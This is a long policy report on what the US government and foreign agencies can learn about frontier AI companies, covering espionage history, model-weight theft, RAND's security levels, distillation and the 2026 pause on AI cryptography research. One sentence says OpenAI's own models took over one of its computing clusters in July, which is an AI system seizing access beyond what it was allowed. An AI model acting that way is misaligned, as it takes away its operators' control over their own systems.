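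### The case for confidentiality

The administration has said little about why it won't publish the framework, but there are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them, which is why CAISI keeps some of its tests private. A foreign agency might learn from the questions which hacking skills worry the NSA most. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it. Companies are unlikely to show officials an unreleased model if a competitor could request the results. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing sensitive details about many models in one place could attract attackers, which is a reason to limit who sees them even inside the government.

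These reasons for secrecy apply to the tests and to what companies submit, but they are much weaker for the framework's legal basis or the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Center for American Progress warns that without published rules, an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party. It offers no evidence that this has happened. Secrecy may also fail to keep the terms from foreign governments, because staff at many companies have now seen them.

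### What a home agency can learn

The 2023 duty and the current arrangements give the US government different parts of the picture:

| Information | Reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | Arrangements since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released models' results | Public, plus safety test reports | Public, plus government tests |
| Unreleased models' results | Safety tests of models above the threshold | Mainly hacking skills, if the company submits the model |
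| Training methods | No general duty to disclose them | Only what a company chooses to explain |
| Model weights | Who held them and how they protected them | Use of the model; no right to a copy |
| Plans | Planned training runs | Mostly upcoming releases |

Released models are the easiest to learn about, because a home agency can use everything the public has and may also get the company's help with testing. For unreleased models, an agency's knowledge depends on what the company submits and which skills the government tests. The June order doesn't cover research speed, so a US agency may have learned more about that from METR's public study of Anthropic than from its own government's access.

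Training methods are the biggest gap in what an agency can learn about AI companies in its own country. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the framework may face more probing questions about how they built their models and what data they used. The companies can decline to answer, and testers don't need the answers to find out whether a model can break into a computer.

Governments sometimes hold model weights without the right to study them. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Government scientists could use the model, but running a model reveals little about how it was made.

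Officials can learn about companies' plans because companies that want electricity, land or government contracts have to say what they intend to build. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 also directs the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other officials to help companies secure their data centers. Through this work, officials could learn what a company is building, though they would probably learn less about which model it plans to train there.

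### Does the rest of the government know?

The June order's section on frontier models names the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to lead the work, and several other offices to advise. It mentions neither the CIA nor the director of national intelligence, although it allows coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate". It also requires suitable limits on how the government uses and discloses what companies show it. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether an NSA employee who tests a model may describe the results to an analyst who studies China, even one at the NSA.

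American intelligence analysts usually assess foreign countries, not their own, which is why the CIA had to pay outsiders in 1951 to estimate American strength. But an analyst who wants to know how far China trails the United States in AI needs figures for both countries. If the American figures come only from released models, the analyst will underestimate the American lead by however far the companies' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones.

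Members of Congress may know even less than analysts do. In July the Congressional Research Service, which works for them, noted that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. Several senators later wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. The law requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, but officials could argue that testing a commercial product for hacking ability is a cybersecurity task rather than an intelligence activity. A committee can issue subpoenas, though usually only if its majority agrees.

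Allied governments are also unsure what access they will have to models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the kind of early access it had to Fable 5.

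## Can a foreign agency find out what companies keep secret?

A foreign agency can't order OpenAI to answer its questions, so it has to rely on informants, hacking, and what it can work out from the company's products. People who think these will be enough usually cite the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies followed closely while most of the US Congress knew nothing about it.

### What the Soviet Union learned about the bomb

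In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how Western physicists had reacted to his work. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. He found no reaction and noticed that the leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

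Flyorov was right, but Moscow already had better sources. In autumn 1941 a Soviet agent in the British government, probably John Cairncross, had passed on British findings that a uranium bomb was feasible. Stalin's government restarted uranium research in September 1942, and it's hard to separate the effect of Flyorov's letter from the effect of the spies' reports. His method would work less well on AI companies, which normally publish little about their best models.

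Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, far more than a journal could, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history written to draw lessons for AI. Fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees were spies, but several held important positions. Two of them separately passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test. The second account was valuable because Soviet leaders worried that the first might be American disinformation. The two most important spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, described methods for separating uranium. Others supplied plans of a plant at Oak Ridge and physical samples. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered his help.

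Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language study of the Soviet programme, thought it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies, two or three years later than it did. Michael Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides mostly with Holloway, because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but treats the estimate as a subjective guess. Some of the time saved may also be due to the Smyth Report, an official account of the American project released in August 1945, which Soviet engineers used as a general guide.

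Even a small saving could have mattered a lot. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the United States.

### Did Stalin know more than Congress?

Most members of Congress voted for money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared that Congress would cut off its budget or investigate him after the war. War Department officials told a handful of congressional leaders about it in 1944, when the project needed more money. Harry Truman, then a senator, had asked about the project in 1943 and dropped the matter at the war secretary's request. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

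The saying that Stalin knew more than Congress is therefore true of nearly all its members, but most of them knew nothing about the project, so knowing more than they did took very little. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that one of the main aims of the project's security was to hide it from American politicians and the public, and that it succeeded at this but failed to stop Soviet spies. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching the spies. If the project had put more effort into catching spies and less into avoiding Congress, Stalin might not have known more than Congress did.

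Holloway thought that spying would have played an even larger role if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

### Secret projects that foreign agencies missed

American intelligence badly misjudged when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. About two months before the first Soviet test in August 1949, US analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. They learned of the test when an aircraft collected radioactive debris from it. The United States had a strong motive to find out and plenty of money, but few informants in a closed society.

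The Soviet Union later hid something much larger, a biological weapons programme, for about 15 years. In the early 1970s, around the time it joined the treaty banning such weapons, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people on the programme. Western agencies suspected cheating, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they didn't understand the scale until the head of one of Biopreparat's institutes defected to Britain in 1989.

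History books leave out projects that nobody exposed, which makes spying look more reliable than it is, but they also leave out spies whom nobody caught, which has the opposite effect. The public learned about Hall only in 1995, half a century after he passed on the design.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

American AI companies are more like the Manhattan Project than Biopreparat. They need the best researchers, many of whom come from abroad. Their staff can travel, talk to friends at other companies and resign. AI spies might be motivated by nationalism or a belief that software should be open, as some atomic spies were motivated by communism. Money is probably a stronger motive now, because the penalties for stealing from a private company are much lower than those for atomic spying.

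Stolen knowledge could also undermine controls on hardware, as it undermined controls on uranium ore in the 1940s. The Western Allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality ore, but the plutonium design let the Soviet Union manage with poorer ore. Better training methods could similarly help a Chinese company make up for some of the chips it can't buy.

How much a spy can achieve depends on what the leading company knows that others don't. According to the scaling hypothesis, current techniques will produce transformative AI if companies make the models large enough. If that is right, stealing a clever idea matters less than having the chips, although a spy could still pass on useful engineering details. A spy would also struggle to steal what researchers call taste, a sense of which experiments are worth trying. Researchers acquire it by working with good colleagues and can't easily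 write it down, so a foreign laboratory would have to hire someone who has it.

The analogy is weakest for model weights. The Soviet Union had the design of a bomb by 1945 but needed four more years to make the plutonium and test the result. Someone who steals weights has the finished product and only needs enough chips to run it. But a bomb design stays useful for decades, while AI companies replace their best models every few months, so an agency that wanted to keep up would need a steady supply of information.

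### Three confirmed thefts

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

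In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence on that point, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

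The case shows that an employee could take valuable secrets from Google for most of a year, but not that the Chinese government asked for them or that any Chinese agency read them.

The second theft is more relevant to AI progress. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a New York Times story, says the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff.

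OpenAI disclosed the third theft itself. In May 2026, hackers reached two employees' devices during a wider attack on software developers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The hackers had access to some of the company's internal code, but OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* that they had taken only a limited number of login credentials.

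| Theft | What the thief took | Progress data? | Training methods? | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Details of chips, networks and supercomputer software | Little | Mainly how to run training on many chips | No |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Technical details from staff discussions | Probably | In part | No |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Limited login credentials | No | No | No |

The 2023 OpenAI case supports Kokotajlo's narrow version of the strong claim, in which rivals learn what is happening without obtaining weights or code. An outsider, apparently working alone, found a place where employees discussed their newest work. A foreign agency with more people and money could presumably have done the same.

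None of the three cases confirms that a foreign agency stole secrets from a frontier AI company. That is weak evidence that none has, since agencies try not to get caught and companies don't always report what they find. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that some agency has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that the public would have heard of such a theft by now with a probability of only 20%. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only slightly, to 44%:

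0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the boldest public claims about spying. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI risks, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. They write that all American frontier companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". They also repeat a claim from company insiders, who told them during an investigation finished in early 2024 that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

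Readers can check very little of this. Harris and Harris don't name the insiders, and they blacked out some passages. In a footnote, they list public cases to show that the insiders' concerns were justified, including Ding's theft, an attempt to hack OpenAI employees, and Chinese intrusions into Microsoft's cloud. None of these cases involved stealing a frontier model's weights, and OpenAI said it had blocked the attempt on its staff. The judge in Ding's case later found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. One insider described a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese lab because "probably" everything in it was being spied on. The joke suggests that staff feared spying, but most of them were in no position to know whether it was happening.

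"Penetrated" is also a vague word. It could mean that one employee sometimes chats to a Chinese official, which is quite plausible at companies with thousands of employees and would be enough to reveal that a new model had doubled research speed. It could also mean that an agency can copy any file it likes, which is a much bigger claim and needs much better evidence.

Harris and Harris also make the more defensible claim that Beijing may at times have had a better idea of OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did, because Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies don't. This is the modern version of the saying about Stalin and Congress. The claim was most plausible in early 2025, after President Trump had revoked the requirement to report large training runs. The US government has since obtained early access to some models, but mainly to test their hacking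 skills.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gives companies a scale for judging their defences. A company reaches a level if it could probably stop most attacks by a certain kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
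| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

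The same agency can count as level 4 or level 5, depending on how much it wants the weights. A company could therefore improve its security every year and still become less safe if foreign governments made its models a top priority. RAND expected companies to need years of work and help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced new protections for the weights of what was then its best model. They were designed to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but Anthropic said they didn't cover states that specifically targeted the company or the most sophisticated insiders. This level of protection corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. A month earlier, Harris and Harris had written that most frontier companies had improved somewhat but were still far from able to counter attacks that a state made a priority. Both assessments are more than a year and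 a half old, and the companies have had time and money to improve since, but the incidents of 2026 aren't reassuring. A criminal group reached OpenAI's code in May, and in July OpenAI's own models took over one of its computing clusters.

RAND's security scale covers only model weights. Even at a company that reached level 5, one researcher who talks to outsiders could still reveal progress data and many of the company's training methods.

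### Distillation

A company can also learn from a rival's model without stealing any files. In distillation, developers ask a strong "teacher" model many questions and train a "student" model on the answers. For each question x and teacher's answer y, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer. If the probability rises from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. After enough examples, the student also gives better answers to similar questions that nobody has asked the teacher.

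Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is appealing because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then use it many times. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had also distilled models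 from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers can distill only a model they can use, so distillation reveals nothing about a model that a company keeps to itself. It also copies what the teacher model does without showing how the company trained that model. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation could end up depending on other companies' breakthroughs.

How much of China's progress comes from distillation is disputed. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported jointly that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. Their investigation was mainly about why American companies use Chinese models. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the findings drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency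 advisories, so the public can't check all the evidence. The Select Committee had already gone further in 2025, calling it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

DeepSeek denied a version of this charge. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the company said it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text written by other companies' AI. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher who reviewed the paper, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

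The US and Chinese governments also disagree about distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

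The American position contains a tension that both sides could use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models may only appear comparable, on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If so, distillation is a better explanation for Chinese models' high scores on some public tests than for real gains in ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this description in CAISI's test, coming close to GPT-5.5 on public science questions but falling far behind on a private programming test. But a developer could get the same pattern without using an American model, by training on questions similar to the public ones.

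### What the Chinese lag shows about leaks

Public estimates in 2026 put the best downloadable Chinese models about three to eight months behind American ones. In 2025, the House committee on China put the American lead at about three months rather than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. People sometimes treat such a short gap as proof that secrets are leaking.

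These figures compare released models, so they can't tell an agency how far apart the companies' best internal models are. For that it would need to know both countries' internal gaps:

lag between internal models = lag between released models + US internal gap − Chinese internal gap

If Chinese models are released six months after equivalent American ones, and American companies hold their models back for three months while Chinese companies hold theirs back for one, the internal gap is eight months. An American company that held its best model back for longer would widen the internal gap without changing the public one.

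A lag of several months is some evidence against the claim that China regularly steals weights and gives them to its companies. A company that received the weights of the best American model could match it almost immediately, if it had the chips to run the model. But an agency might keep stolen weights for its own use, and the theft would then never show up in public test scores.

A short lag doesn't require spying either. Google has no spy agency, yet it released a reasoning model in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek previewed one a month before Google's release. Researchers at all these companies read the same papers, and they knew from o1's release that such a model was possible. Chinese companies may also have had more computing power than export controls were supposed to allow. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals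 China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) presents smuggled chips as another way China catches up.

The history of o1 suggests that news of a breakthrough spreads faster than the method. OpenAI had an early version by November 2023. That month, journalists reported that a secret project called Q* had alarmed some of its staff, so a foreign agency could have learned about it from the press. DeepSeek previewed R1 a year later, only two months after o1 went on sale. DeepSeek may still have developed the method mostly by itself, since it had published R1's main training algorithm in February 2024, before the public could use o1.

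Claude Mythos Preview is a newer example and harder to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest downloadable model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. The committee concluded that China was no longer safely six months behind in hacking, although Barry's index put another recent Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Few people could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have found it hard to distil. Z.ai could have learned from later public models, obtained stolen methods, or made the same advances independently, and the five-month gap doesn't show which.

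Unreleased models could provide a better test. If Chinese companies depend mainly on distillation, they should catch up faster on abilities that customers can use than on those that American companies withhold. If they depend on informants or hacking, withholding a model should make less difference. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so a Chinese model that soon matched it couldn't have been trained on Model 2's answers bought from Anthropic. But outsiders would need to know how well Model 2 performs to run this test.

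## What happened when governments restricted the publication of research?

A government can lose a secret without any spying, because other researchers may make the same discovery and publish it. The US government has tried to prevent this since the 1940s, first in nuclear physics and then in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. Its restrictions in those fields delayed publication by between a few months and almost three decades. In late 2026 it reportedly asked three AI companies to stop part of their research.

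### Atomic secrecy

The earliest restrictions were voluntary. In 1940 American physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission, which partly explains why Flyorov, in Voronezh, noticed that such papers had stopped appearing. One withheld paper showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that graphite wouldn't work, and the German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about whether the withheld paper mattered, since German army researchers had some evidence that purer graphite would work and may have rejected it as too expensive.

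After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called restricted data. It covers nearly everything about designing atomic weapons, making their material and using that material for power, until the government declassifies it. The category applies no matter who produces the information, so even a physicist who works out something about bombs at home, without ever seeing a classified document, is not allowed to publish it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Under the original Act, people who disclosed restricted data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

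American scientists had successfully fought an earlier bill that they thought gave the army too much control. They had less success against secrecy, because Congress tightened the secrecy clauses of the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Britain had the strongest grounds for complaint, because it had contributed scientists and research to the wartime project under secret agreements that promised further cooperation, and the Act ended that cooperation. British scientists rebuilt the missing knowledge, partly from memory, and tested a bomb in October 1952.

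The Act delayed the Soviet atomic bomb little, if at all, since spies had sent the plutonium design to Moscow in 1945. It may have delayed other countries' hydrogen bombs more. American scientists found the key idea in 1951 and tested it in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. France took eight years to get from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, so the idea was evidently hard to find even for a government with good physicists and a weapons programme.

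### The Nth Country Experiment

By the 1960s, American officials wanted to know how much their secrecy still protected. In spring 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three physicists to design a nuclear weapon powerful enough to matter militarily. They had just finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the next, unknown country to get the bomb.

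The physicists finished in April 1967, after three person-years of work over about two and a half years. One participant called it "truly a do-it-yourself project". Experts at the laboratory evidently considered the design credible. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

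The experiment tested only the design. Nobody built the weapon or made any material for it, which was the expensive part for every country that tried. Unlike the physicists of 1942, the three also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of nuclear physics that governments had since published or declassified. The result therefore shows that the secrecy of the basic design had lost most of its value within about 20 years, not that secrecy had been useless in the 1940s.

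The spread of nuclear weapons supports this reading. Only six more countries have built them since the experiment began, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and South Africa, which gave its weapons up. Many more countries could have found three good physicists, but treaties, alliances and the difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium held them back more than a lack of published designs.

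### The Progressive case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for The Progressive, a left-wing American magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and pieced the idea together from encyclopedias, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Morland wanted to show that secrecy kept Americans from debating nuclear policy but hid little from foreign governments. People now make a similar argument about AI.

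The Department of Energy decided that parts of the draft were restricted data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, banned publication. Warren doubted that the article was a recipe for a bomb. But he reasoned that wrongly banning it would harm free speech, whereas wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

The lawsuit itself revealed information. To prove that passages were secret, officials had to identify them, which showed everyone involved that Morland had guessed well. A researcher working for the defence found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In September a small newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a long letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue.

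The ban delayed the article by about six months and made it famous. Five governments had already tested hydrogen bombs by then, and nobody has shown publicly that a sixth learned anything useful from Morland's article. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether Congress may declare information secret from the moment it is created.

### A British secret that lasted three years

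In cryptography, unlike bomb-making, a discovery can be complete on paper. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it.

In the best-known scheme, RSA, the recipient multiplies two prime numbers to get n and chooses two matching exponents, e and d. The sender turns a message m into a coded message c, and the recipient turns it back:

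c = m^e mod n

m = c^d mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With the primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and 3 and 7 are suitable exponents. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient computes 31⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The number 33 and the exponent 3 can be public, but anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the secret exponent, 7, so the scheme is safe only if n is too large to split. A mathematician who found a much faster way to split large numbers would break the scheme for everyone who uses it.

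Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography first, but could not publish it. James Ellis argued in 1970 that it was possible, Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a second method in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found RSA in 1977.

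GCHQ didn't disclose its work on public-key cryptography until December 1997. It had kept the work secret for 24 years but had the knowledge to itself for only about three. It gained little in those three years, because it didn't put the methods into wide use and computers of the time would have run them slowly. American researchers got the credit and the patents.

### The NSA and the universities

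Cryptography research at Stanford and MIT worried the NSA, which had until then employed most of the cryptographers in the United States. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the professional society for electrical engineers that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference might break arms export rules. He said he was writing as a private citizen, and a Senate inquiry accepted that the agency hadn't prompted the letter. On a lawyer's advice, Martin Hellman of Stanford gave the university's talks himself to protect two students from possible prosecution. MIT delayed sending out copies of the RSA paper for several months, although Scientific American had already described the method in August.

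The agency then tried the patent system. Under a 1951 law, the government can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Anyone who broke such an order could face two years in prison. Davida's university protested, and newspapers covered the story. The government withdrew his order within about two months and the other later that year.

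Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted legal power to review papers before publication, but he got a voluntary scheme instead. In 1981, a group of academics and officials recommended that authors send the agency their drafts, and that the agency be allowed to ask for changes but not to require them. Davida was the only member to dissent. The NSA asked for changes to few papers, and many researchers never took part.

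Even when a company agreed to withhold a paper, the paper could still leak. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had protected in 1977. An outside reviewer still had a copy and passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it on the internet.

The most successful case of secrecy in this period was at a company, IBM. In 1974 its researchers were designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted three years later. They found a powerful way of attacking such ciphers, designed the standard to resist it, and kept the attack secret at the NSA's request. About 16 years later, around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack after rediscovering it, and Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM researchers, confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. While the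 attack was secret, American data was better protected, but designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that the attack could break.

Attempts to restrict finished software did worse. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption programs as weapons and required a licence to export them. Phil Zimmermann released one such program, PGP, for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then gave up. Courts began to treat program code as speech, and the government dropped most of the rules in 2000. To comply with the rules, companies had built deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

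### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1982 the dispute had spread to other sciences. That August, Defense Department officials forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego, a few days before or during the event. The National Academy of Sciences had already set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study whether open science helped the Soviet military.

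The panel's members received classified briefings. They concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but that universities and scientific publications accounted for very little of the damage. Most of the harmful losses came through spying, illegal sales and ordinary trade. The panel recommended leaving nearly all university research open and classifying the small part that clearly needed protection. For a narrow grey area in between, it allowed milder limits if a field met all of these conditions:

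- The field is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic discovery and application.
- The technology has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or other friendly countries that have the information protect it equally well.

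President Reagan adopted the main recommendation in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work, and where possible it should decide whether to do so before funding it. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy two months after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

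NSDD-189 protects less than scientists sometimes assume. It covers federally funded research whose results researchers would ordinarily publish, and it leaves existing laws in force, including those on atomic secrets and exports. A professor's paper on prime numbers falls under it, but research that an AI company pays for and keeps secret for commercial reasons normally doesn't.

### The pause in AI cryptography research

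*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a current case. In private conversations since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results.

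VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three had complied. Two people cited in a Reuters story, republished in full by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that all three had. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November.

The same sources said the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography research. The agency might see any significant finding first, and ordinary customers might no longer be able to use AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

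The NSA "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," the agency told Axios in a statement quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. It described its work with the companies as a defence against foreign spies who target "their models, research, and people". In the quoted parts of the statement, the agency neither confirms nor denies that it asked for a pause in cryptography. The report of that request and the agency's statement could both be true, since a company can stop looking for ways to break codes while it develops its models at full speed.

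The secret came out in stages. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the agency didn't name the affected systems, and that it and two other government offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that on December 7 the New York Times named elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of public-key methods, as an area of concern.

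Within five days, any foreign agency could have learned from the press that there was something to find, that AI could find it, and roughly where to look. This is much more information than Flyorov had in 1942. The government could hardly have avoided disclosing some of this, since people don't replace their encryption unless they are told there is a problem. The vague warning also caused alarm, and Reuters linked it to a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

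On December 8 Anthropic banned its customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used encryption. The company expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on one of its main models, according to *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* (Okeke, 2026). That figure is a poor measure of the burden on cryptographers, because they are a tiny share of Claude's users.

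### Can anyone restrict mathematics?

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, replies that governments have restricted mathematics for decades and that this largely works. History partly supports both views. The NSA kept IBM's attack out of print for 16 years, but GCHQ was alone in having public-key cryptography for only about three.

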